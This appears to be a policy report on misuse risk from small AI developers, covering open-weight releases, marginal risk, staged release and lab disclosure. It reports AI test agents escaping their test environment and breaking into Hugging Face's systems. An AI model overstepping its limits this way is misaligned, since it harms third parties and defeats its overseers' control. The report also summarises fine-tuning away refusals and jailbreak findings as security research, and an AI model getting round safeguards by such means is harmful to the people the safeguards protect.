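Suppose 100 people in a decade try to cause an epidemic, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and one success would kill a million people. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths, which is the average of about a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths and a 99 per cent chance of none.

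| What changes | People who try | Chance of success | Expected deaths | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | none |
| AI raises success 1.42-fold | 100 | 1.42 in 10,000 | 14,200 | 42% |
| Three times as many people try | 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 200% |
| Both | 300 | 1.42 in 10,000 | 42,600 | 326% |

The figure of 1.42 is Active Site's pooled estimate for novices on a typical laboratory task. The estimate is uncertain and comes from harmless work, so the table only illustrates how the quantities combine.

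Uplift trials measure the chance of success. Nobody has measured how many more people would try, although that could matter more. Someone who had never thought an attack feasible might attempt one if a model could plan it for them. But newcomers would probably be less able than the people who would have tried anyway. If 200 newcomers joined 100 people who would have tried anyway, and each newcomer had a quarter of the original chance of success, expected harm would rise by 50 per cent, rather than the 200 per cent if they were equally able.

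Releasing a model's weights could affect all three quantities. No provider can notice misuse of a private copy and close the account, so more people may dare to use one for a crime, and a copy without safeguards may give them better help. For crimes that take little effort, counting attempts makes more sense than counting people, because one fraudster can send a million messages.

### Which actors matter most

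The formula treats everyone who tries as equally able. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the many people with few resources or the few actors with a lot of them pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an attacker has to get through N separate steps between forming the intention and causing the event. If the chance of passing each step is s, then:

chance of success = s^N

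They assume that s rises along an S-shaped curve as an actor's power increases. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors who pass each step 30 per cent of the time, and 10 strong actors who pass each step 90 per cent of the time. If all of them try, the expected number of successes is:

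| Steps | Weak actors | Strong actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 270 | 7.3 |

With ten steps, almost all the danger comes from the strong actors, although there are 1,000 times as many weak ones, but with six steps, more of it comes from the weak actors. Similarly, the likely perpetrator in Sandberg and Nelson's model is a powerful actor, but according to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

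A model that made four of the ten steps trivial would in effect cut the chain to six. Help with only one step does much less. If AI raised the weak actors' chance at a single step from 30 to 90 per cent, their expected successes would triple, but only from 0.06 to 0.18. A very hard step also limits the overall chance of success, so someone with a 1 per cent chance of growing the pathogen has at most a 1 per cent chance overall, however good the advice on the other steps.

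The multiplication assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. In Active Site's trial, more novices completed both the DNA and virus tasks than that assumption predicts, so the model may overstate how much a long chain of steps hinders the most able amateurs. The model also assumes an actor who already intends an attack, whereas many governments have the means to cause an epidemic but no wish to. A small developer with $1 million falls somewhere between amateurs and governments, and can get past some steps by hiring people who know how to do them.

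### The marginal-risk test

The formula gives marginal risk a precise meaning: expected harm if the developer releases the weights, minus expected harm if it doesn't. Nobody knows either number, so researchers have to approach the difference indirectly. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a way to do this, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. They are easiest to follow with an example, such as a new open-weight model that writes convincing emails:

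1. **Specify the threat.** A small fraud ring wants to send tailored emails that trick people into opening a malicious file.
2. **Assess the risk without the release.** The ring can already write emails by hand, use a closed chatbot or download an older model.
3. **Assess existing defences.** Email services filter messages, and browsers and operating systems block many malicious files.
4. **Find evidence of what the release adds.** A trial could compare how many people fall for emails written with the new model and with the older tools.
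5. **Ask how hard it is to defend against the addition.** Better filters might stop the extra emails at little cost.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** The answer might change if the ring were more skilled or the filters worse than expected.

In this example the release probably adds little. Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security*, which summarises a later article by several of the same researchers, reports their view that the main obstacle to such an attack is usually getting past software protections, not writing the email. This is less reassuring for fraud that needs no malicious file, because an email that persuades an accountant to change a supplier's bank details can pass through a secure browser without triggering an alarm.

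Even if releasing a model's weights gives novices only modest help with biological weapons, a small increase in the risk of a pandemic could matter more than a large increase in the number of scam emails, because a vaccine takes far longer to prepare than an email filter.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, hacking and biological weapons, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They think this is partly why the dispute has been so contentious, since researchers examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. The Princeton summary notes, however, that limited evidence of added risk does not show that there is none.

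In its version of the test, NTIA cautions that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe. It also suggests watching closed models for early warning, because evidence of harm may come only after a release. Open models now trail closed ones by a few months, so a dangerous capability found in a closed model will probably appear in open models about that much later.

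### Small additions can accumulate

The main objection to the test is that every release can pass it while the total danger keeps growing. Let H0 be the expected harm before a series of releases and Hn the expected harm after n of them. Then:

Hn − H0 = (H1 − H0) + (H2 − H1) + … + (Hn − H(n−1))

Each bracket is the marginal risk of one release. If each release raises expected harm by 5 per cent, 20 releases raise it by 165 per cent, even though no single developer did anything that looked very dangerous. DeepSeek's December 2026 rule partly has this problem because its main standard, the strongest open-weight model, changes with every release. Its extra requirement for models at the closed frontier limits how much the risk can build up.

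A developer can argue that withholding its weights would achieve nothing if a competitor is about to release a similar model. This is often a fair point about a single decision, since withholding the weights when the competitor is four months behind prevents only four months of added harm. But if five developers all reason this way, their combined releases can do harm that they could have prevented by acting together. The argument therefore supports common standards more than unilateral restraint.

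A regulator could see how danger accumulates across releases by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest release. The baseline could be the open-weight models available on a particular date or an absolute level of danger. Tse and colleagues recommend a milder step, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

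### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025, is a detailed example of this kind of test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers had usually reported how often the released model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can alter. The researchers therefore altered the larger gpt-oss model themselves to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

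The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, a computing budget of at least $1 million and the ability to collect specialised data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. That describes a small developer at the very top of the range, or a somewhat richer one. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train away the model's refusals, then trained it further on each subject with suitable tools, such as a web browser for biology. They had OpenAI's training system and methods, which a small team would lack, so most small developers probably could not have matched their result at the time.

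They compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3, running without refusals, and with three open-weight models: an updated DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The biology results were:

| What the test covers | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
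| Mistakes in laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Written questions about biological attacks | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | worse | clearly better |

On four further tests by SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It remained below o3 in hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) describe the net new harm as limited.

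The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the other open-weight models similar training, which might have improved them too. A more serious weakness is that the tests only asked the models questions, and the Active Site trial showed how large the gap can be between good answers and successful laboratory work. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

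The open-weight models that new releases are compared against have improved quickly. By June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed as well in CAISI's general tests as a closed model released more than six months after o3. Releasing gpt-oss today would add almost nothing to the danger. But a developer could now release a model much more capable than o3 and correctly report that it was only slightly better than the best model already available to download.

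In 2025, OpenAI could also argue that even the altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold for biological risk. A model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed model, as having reached it. Developers can't assume the 2025 argument holds for today's open-weight models without new tests.

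### What openness offers

By August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the July letter in favour of open weights, according to Microsoft. They included Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, as well as OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could drive up sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

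Part of examining each argument is asking how well it holds up if small developers can't do serious harm even with the weights, and if they can.

**Research.** Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers also cannot reproduce an experiment after a company retires the closed model they used. A company's safety filters can block legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online. Some research questions also require the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private. If small developers cannot cause serious harm with AI, there is little reason to deny researchers the weights. If they can, researchers still need access, but the company that made the model could limit it to selected laboratories, which would exclude some talented people who don't work for a well-known institution.

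Open weights let hospitals and banks keep private records on their own machines, a benefit that doesn't depend on what small developers can do. But many of these users don't need the newest model, and an older one that is already public may serve them well. If small developers are capable, privacy is a good argument for releasing models some way behind the frontier, but a weaker one for releasing frontier models.

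**Competition and power.** Nvidia's letter argues that open weights lower prices and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. Kapoor and colleagues are concerned that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may say and do, and that if much of society depends on a few such models, one flaw can affect everyone at once. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected computers worldwide because so many used the same makes of processor.

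Open weights don't always prevent this. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications can inherit a flaw from the same open-weight model, and that a correction only works if each user installs it. But users can at least choose another model or repair their own copy. Concentrated power is just as dangerous whether small developers are weak or strong, and it may well be the larger danger if they are weak. Critics of open weights therefore can't dismiss the argument about concentrated power by proving that some users would misuse the weights.

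The best example of open weights helping defenders is from the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safeguards stopped leading American models from helping Hugging Face investigate, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A closed provider could offer approved defenders a less restricted version, but Hugging Face needed help at once and GLM-5.2 was available.

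If small attackers are strong, defenders need good tools more, but attackers can download the same model, so a release helps overall only if defenders use it faster or better. This is plausible for a company that can repair its software centrally. It is much less plausible for biology, where a model might help to design a vaccine but can't test or manufacture one. If small attackers are weak, the argument that releases help defenders has to rest on other threats, such as governments and well-funded criminal groups.

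Some defensive uses don't require public weights. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It could do both while keeping the weights on its own servers.

### What a developer gives up

The signatories of the July letter concede that a developer can't control its weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

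Releasing weights is a concern even if small developers are weak now, because later methods can make old weights more useful. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its description of the newer model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to further training, including a rise on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organisation with enough skill and computing power could in principle have done something similar. Tests before GLM-5.2's release could not have measured what later training would add. A small developer probably couldn't repeat that training today, but the weights will still be available when training becomes cheaper.

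If small developers can build capable models, the fact that released weights can't be recalled matters most for the first model to reach a given dangerous ability, because each comparable model after it adds less danger.

The other main concern is that users can remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI's researchers reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero while preserving its performance on general tests. Some models rarely refuse such requests even without modification. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks SaferAI set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

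Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on almost any request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed model's developer can fix such flaws, so safeguards still give closed models an advantage, though a smaller one than their existence suggests. Refusals on an open-weight model offer very little protection if small developers are capable of serious harm, and it then matters much more whether the model learned the dangerous material in the first place. If small developers lack that capability, removing the refusals gives them information they can't use.

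Evidence on the danger of current releases is mixed. In July 2026, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. This was good evidence that Kimi K3 added less danger than some people feared, but within weeks Z.ai announced a model with a considerably higher overall score on the same test. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably accelerate the threat significantly. OpenAI had signed the letter supporting open weights a month earlier, so a company can evidently support open weights in general and still worry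 about particular releases.

Zhang doubts that defenders will keep up. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to protect every way in, and an early survey of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. This asymmetry makes each release more worrying if small attackers are strong; otherwise, it mainly helps actors who were already dangerous.

### Releasing in stages

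Staged release, which OpenAI used for the different sizes of GPT-2, can also work for a single model. The developer offers it through its own service first, then gives the weights to selected researchers, and then decides whether to publish them. Tse and colleagues sort release decisions into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards.
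- In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- In the red zone, it suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

*Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes that developers open a model only after there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. It is hard to know what evidence would be enough. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A very strict standard of proof would therefore prevent almost every release, including harmless ones. It would be more practical to require stronger evidence as a model's abilities and the possible damage increase.

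Z.ai tried a short staged release with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. It gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and said it would spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

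The two-week delay let those partners examine the model before attackers had it, but many organisations need months to repair their systems. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release. Its description of the published model lists the same score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, that Axios reported on the day of the announcement, so Z.ai has published no sign that the extra work reduced the model's hacking ability. If that work mainly strengthened the model's refusals, a skilled user could remove them.

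Even a longer delay before releasing the weights would have done little to prevent attacks built from new security fixes, such as Epoch AI's October attack on Firefox, because in August defenders could not have fixed flaws that nobody had found yet.

Z.ai's licence also requires some companies that host the model for others to undergo a security review by Z.ai once their revenue passes a certain level. A criminal with a private copy can ignore this requirement, and Kapoor and colleagues would expect the same of any licence. But running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, so many small users will rely on a host, which can watch for abuse. The memory requirement is a real obstacle for a hobbyist but a minor one for a team with $1 million, because three rented H100s have enough memory for the smallest version and cost about $8 an hour.

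If small developers can't do serious harm with AI, a two-week delay prevents little harm and barely inconveniences legitimate users. If they can, a staged release gives defenders time to make repairs and lets the developer cancel if the test results are bad enough. Being able to cancel matters most for biology, because a few weeks or months is not enough time to prepare for a new pathogen. Z.ai announced its two-week timetable before it had finished testing and did not say publicly what result would make it keep the weights private. Its Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, and by then users had also published 37 compressed versions of the model and three fine-tuned ones.

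## What well-funded labs can disclose without helping small developers do harm

A lab that keeps its weights private can still publish other things, such as its training code or a list of accidents its models have caused. A small developer could use some of these, but others would be almost worthless to it. For instance, a team with $1 million could do little with a recipe for a $100 million training run.

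| What the lab discloses | What a small developer gains | What a rich rival gains | What the public and regulators gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training methods and code | Little from methods that need a large training run, more from cheap ways to improve an open-weight model | Possibly months of research | A chance to check claims and reproduce results |
| Training data | Data it could not afford to produce, especially in biology | Lower costs and clues about the recipe | Evidence about bias, copyright and hazardous material |
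| Test scores | Almost nothing from a closed model's scores, but an open-weight model's scores help it choose what to download | A target to beat | A way to compare models and notice dangerous trends |
| The fact that something is possible | Little, unless doing it is cheap | A reason to invest and a direction to try | Early warning |
| Risk assessments | Almost nothing, if they leave out hazardous details | Some idea of the lab's plans | Reasons for a decision that outsiders can criticise |
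| Incident reports | A working trick, if nobody has fixed the flaw | A warning about its own systems | Evidence of real harm |
| What models do inside the lab | Almost nothing | Signs of how far ahead the lab is, and why | Knowledge of the most capable models before their release |

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a model for working out who gains from a publication. It covers only the publication's effect on misuse and leaves out other benefits of open research, such as economic growth.

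How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they come across the research, understand it, and have whatever else they need to use it. Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to apply the result but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

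Some invented numbers show how this works for a cheap fine-tuning method:

| Would-be attackers | Number | Could use the method | Of those, would have found it anyway | Newly able to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone amateurs | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 10 |
| Skilled small teams | 50 | 60% | 10% | 27 |
| State programmes | 5 | 100% | 90% | 0.5 |

Small teams gain most here. If using the method took a $50 million training run, the first two rows would fall to zero.

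The zone also depends on what the lab publishes. An original idea mostly helps strong researchers who were close to reaching it themselves. Code helps people who couldn't write it from the paper, and weights help people who can't pay for the training. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published a version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the model was futile. They showed that a very small team could copy it, but copying a published design is much easier than inventing one.

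Shevlane and Dafoe ask what decision about a risky publication a researcher would want the whole field to make. They exclude the common defense that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because many small releases, each defended this way, could add up to a large danger.

A publication helps defenders most when it tells them something new, a fix exists, and the fix is easy for everyone to adopt. Publishing a software flaw usually helps if the maker has had time to fix it. Programmers can often repair the flaw within weeks, the repair removes it completely, and computers install the update automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw themselves. The case for publishing has weakened since 2020, because cheap AI models can now turn some published fixes into attacks before users install the fixes.

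In other fields, a disclosed weakness can be harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of the building's locks. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. In biology there may be no fix at all. Scientists have worked on an HIV vaccine for decades without success, so a paper that helps someone make a virus that is as hard to vaccinate against might give defenders nothing they can use in time.

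AI research falls somewhere in between, since many of its misuses exploit ordinary social habits. People trust familiar voices, for example, and criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. No software update can remove that trust. Detection software may help, but it can also help attackers, who could use a copy of the detector to discard everything it flags. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles which had already passed their detector were harder to catch afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications do more for misuse than for defence.

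Computer security researchers have long experience with protecting systems without relying on secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace this approach to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a well-built system's design can make an attack harder. But people who rely on secrecy tend to build weaker systems, and outsiders can't point out the mistakes. When AOL and Netflix published customer data in the 2000s that they believed was anonymous, researchers showed how to identify people in it. Those embarrassing releases led to better methods for protecting privacy.

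The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hall and colleagues are mostly thinking of knowledge of how a system works and where it fails, which its owner can use to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe worry more about knowledge that lets someone build a new tool and use it against others. A lab's account of its safeguards is mostly the first kind, and a method for making models more capable is mostly the second.

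### What a training method is worth without computing power

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, sort algorithmic insights by when developers use them:

- Training insights, such as the transformer, improve how a developer builds the original model.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
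- Deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers from it. Quantization and tool-using harnesses are examples.

These insights are harder to contain than weights. A weights file is huge and can stay on a few guarded servers, but the idea behind the transformer can be explained in a short conversation. Many employees need to know a method to do their jobs, and it also exists in code and documents. Customers can sometimes infer it from the product. For example, once one company sells a model that reasons step by step, its rivals know that the approach works. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

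Labs also have a reason to publish. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* notes that a secretive lab may struggle to recruit researchers, because they want to build a reputation outside their company. Secrecy therefore probably delays the spread of most insights by weeks or years rather than preventing it.

Stolen or published weights can be used immediately, but applying an insight takes computing power, data and skill. Suppose a lab discovers a training method that halves the operations needed for a given performance. Under the scaling law, a small developer who spends $1 million on training would reach a loss of about 1.92 without the method and about 1.90 with it, compared with 1.80 for a model trained with 10^26 operations. At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, publishing the method would shorten the small developer's wait of more than five years by eight months. The saving may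 be even smaller, because some efficiency gains appear only in much larger runs.

A rich rival gains far more from these disclosures than a small developer does. RAND cites an estimate that DeepSeek, the usual example of clever methods making up for scarce chips, had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek could test its ideas at a scale that no small developer could afford.

Post-training and deployment insights are the exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that cheap fine-tuning, prompting and harnesses could let small teams, or even individuals, get much more out of public models. The cheap imitations of DeepSeek-R1 showed how much developers can do on a small budget once someone else has trained a good model. If a lab has reason to withhold any method, it is probably a cheap one that greatly improves a dangerous skill in an open-weight model.

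But small teams can also afford the experiments needed to find cheap methods, and AI may increasingly help them. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that Locus, research software from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7 per cent on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model. Locus also beat the human baseline, though only with huge amounts of computing power. If such automated research gets cheaper, keeping post-training methods secret will delay small developers less.

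Small developers can also benefit from a paper they couldn't use themselves. A well-funded company might use a lab's published training method to build an open-weight model. If the method lets the company catch up with the lab in four months instead of five, everyone can download the model a month sooner. For expensive methods, this is probably the main way publication helps small developers.

Knowing that something is possible likewise helps mainly those with the means to do it. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. That encouraged governments with enough money and uranium, but did not help private individuals. By contrast, the news in the 2022 drug-discovery case was that a small company had used a medicine-finding model to propose nerve agents in six hours. Even then, the news gave only the idea to an attacker, who would still have needed the model and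 the chemistry.

### The early argument was about rich developers

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders promised to share their work with everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AI systems, used by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor.

In *Should AI Be Open?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) worried more about careless developers than malicious ones. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't test. If Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can use it while Dr. Good is still testing. Alexander argued that openness would therefore let "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

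The argument assumes that AI could improve so suddenly, in a "hard takeoff", that there would be no time to correct mistakes, and that such an AI would be hard to control. Alexander accepts that openness makes more sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because it keeps any one group from gaining too much power.

Dr. Amoral runs the stolen lead on a supercomputer, so he is not a small developer. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever worried about the same sort of person, "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware", in an email that Willison (2024) quotes. He thought OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building advanced AI. For the time being, he considered sharing everything the right strategy, partly because it helped with recruitment.

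*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that published results would help create more rivals to DeepMind, some of them less committed to safety. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, considered a fast takeoff unlikely and predicted that governments could detect secret projects from the resources they use, and would stop them if the public demanded it. This prediction is plausible for a project that needs a large data centre, but much less so for someone fine-tuning a model on one rented server.

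In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a lab can be open about some things and closed about others. He thought openness about safety techniques and an organisation's goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long term, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race to develop AI so close that a developer who paused for safety would lose. He favoured partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a lab's plans. This distinction is still useful, and it depends little on what a person with $1 million can do.

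### The dispute over building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought openness would make the AI race worse, but he has changed his mind. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he expects a company that builds AGI (AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) to hide it for months while using it to build even better systems. Its leaders would keep it secret because they would fear public backlash, government intervention and faster rivals.

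Kokotajlo warns that only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and that under pressure they might wrongly decide it was. He also warns that even if the AI was trustworthy, a tiny group of executives and officials would control an extremely powerful technology and might use it to keep power.

He no longer thinks secrecy would slow the race, because rivals are already going about as fast as they can and foreign governments will probably find out anyway. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though the project was kept secret from Congress.

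Kokotajlo doesn't want labs to publish their weights, because terrorists could use them. He proposes that labs do the following:

- publish their best internal test scores once their models pass a certain level;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally;
- publish a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, and keep it up to date;
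- let employees criticise the safety case in public without getting approval first.

He admits that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into looking for problems. He is not confident in the specific proposals.

One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that these measures could greatly speed up other American companies and open-weight developers. Internal scores would show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money, and access to the models would allow distillation.

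Another commenter replied that the right comparison is between whole industries with and without such a rule. They questioned whether companies would spend more on safety if their competitors were further behind, and whether that would matter more than bringing in people from outside the industry. Investors and insiders may already know roughly what the labs have, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. The first commenter found this fairly persuasive, but saw a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would on balance reduce spending on safety.

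The first commenter also suggested that the disagreement might be about the size of the speed-up, which probably differs a lot between Kokotajlo's proposals. A rival can learn from a score that a problem is solvable, but a safety case can leave out the training recipe. Giving researchers access carries the largest risk and is the only one of the four proposals that could directly help a small developer. If 10,000 researchers each generated 10 million tokens, they would produce 100 billion, as much as MiniMax may have collected from Claude. A limit of 100,000 tokens each would cut the total to 1 billion, a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates it takes to distil R1. Even so, a small group of dishonest researchers could pool enough text for a 1,000-example distillation. The commenters suggested monitoring, low limits and human checks on about one conversation in 1,000. These would make large-scale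 copying difficult but probably wouldn't stop every small leak.

A third commenter doubted that much was left to hide, because everyone knows which problems researchers are trying to solve next, such as longer tasks and better memory. Another thought openness would not spread power, since the government might take over the project once it learned of it. That objection is harder to answer, because disclosure lets more people notice an abuse of power, but they still need courts, elections or some other means to stop it.

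### Models that the public never sees

The dispute matters even if nobody is close to AGI, because labs use models internally before they sell them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition and that it didn't plan to release for months. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expect the gap between internal and released models to grow. A company whose model speeds up AI research has good reason not to sell it to competitors. A commenter on *speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1* is less worried and expects strong competition and gradual progress, which would make a large hidden lead less likely.

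Internal models can harm outsiders before anyone sells them, as OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders can also gain access to internal models through accidental leaks. In July 2025, a US government employee leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's, and keeping the models' existence secret would not have stopped someone who found the password from using them.

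Delaney and Acharya recommend that companies tell the government about their most capable internal models, how they use them and how they protect them. CAISI could also begin testing earlier in development. The months before release would then be an "adaptation buffer" in which security companies could use the new model to find and fix flaws.

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that labs usually announce a capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. If an open-weight model with that capability follows two to seven months after release, defenders who are told when the capability first appears would have roughly five to 16 months before anyone can download such a model, rather than the two to seven they would have if told only at release. Telling defenders early barely helps small developers, because knowing that a lab has a powerful model doesn't let them use it.

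Telling only the government protects technical secrets better than telling everyone, but it doesn't address Kokotajlo's worry about a few executives and officials making every decision. It therefore suits the details of a biological test better than the basic facts about what a lab's best model can do.

### Where safety disclosure really could help an attacker

Fear that small developers will do harm is a poor reason for a lab to hide its safety practices in general. A fraud ring can't build anything from a description of who may stop a release, how often a lab tests its models or how many serious incidents it has had. Most people won't read such documents, but they benefit when experts do, just as they benefit from building inspections they don't understand. Labs may have other reasons for secrecy, such as lawsuits, embarrassment or competition, and should defend those openly.

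Disclosure and safety do conflict over detailed tests of hazardous capabilities. Anthropic reported the average number of critical failures in biologists' virology plans, which lets readers see whether newer models help more. An attacker could use a list of those failures, with the graders' corrections, to improve a plan. Expert answers to difficult laboratory questions could also serve as training data, which is often what a small team lacks most. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because developers could train their models to pass it. Hall and colleagues find no good parallel in computer security for this problem, in which disclosing how a system works can make the system less useful.

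If a lab publishes only its conclusion, readers have to trust it. Readers can tell that Reflection AI's biology trial lacked an internet-only group and that Active Site's trial was too small to detect a moderate effect only because both organisations described their methods. A lab can safely publish how many people took part, what training they had, which tools each group used and how uncertain the result is. It can give the questions, transcripts and graders' notes to government testers and a few independent biologists, who can then say publicly whether they agree with the conclusion.

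Weaknesses in safeguards call for a different approach. If a researcher finds a way around a closed model's refusals, the developer can fix it before the researcher publishes. Hall and colleagues describe this kind of graded disclosure as normal in computer security, although AI companies' terms of service often discourage the research. With an open-weight model, nobody can fix every copy. CAISI still disclosed that GLM-5.2's refusals fail when a user builds an attack step by step. This was probably right, because a wrongdoer could have found the weakness in an afternoon, and companies that host the model needed to know not to rely on its refusals. Publishing the exact prompts would have helped those companies little and saved attackers some work.

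A lab that filters its training data can explain how the filter works, how much it removed and how well the filtered model resists retraining. But publishing a list of every document removed would help someone find the material they need to restore the missing knowledge.

The hardest cases are methods that make models both safer and more useful. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, suspects that labs have a store of research on making models behave as intended that they can't publish because it would reveal their post-training methods. RLHF, for example, made language models much better at following instructions, which helps with safety but also makes them more useful to criminals. If its inventors had kept it secret, other developers would have had less capable models for a while, but also fewer ways to control them.

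A lab in this position could share the method with other labs and selected safety researchers first, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest for some risky knowledge. That would reduce the risk from small developers. But the lab would still bear the commercial cost of helping rivals, which is probably the stronger reason labs keep such work private.

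## How laws treat small and large developers

Any law that puts duties on AI developers has to define which developers it covers. Most legislators want to cover the companies behind the most powerful models and exempt small teams. This distinction is not simple to draw, because a small team can download a powerful model that somebody else trained.

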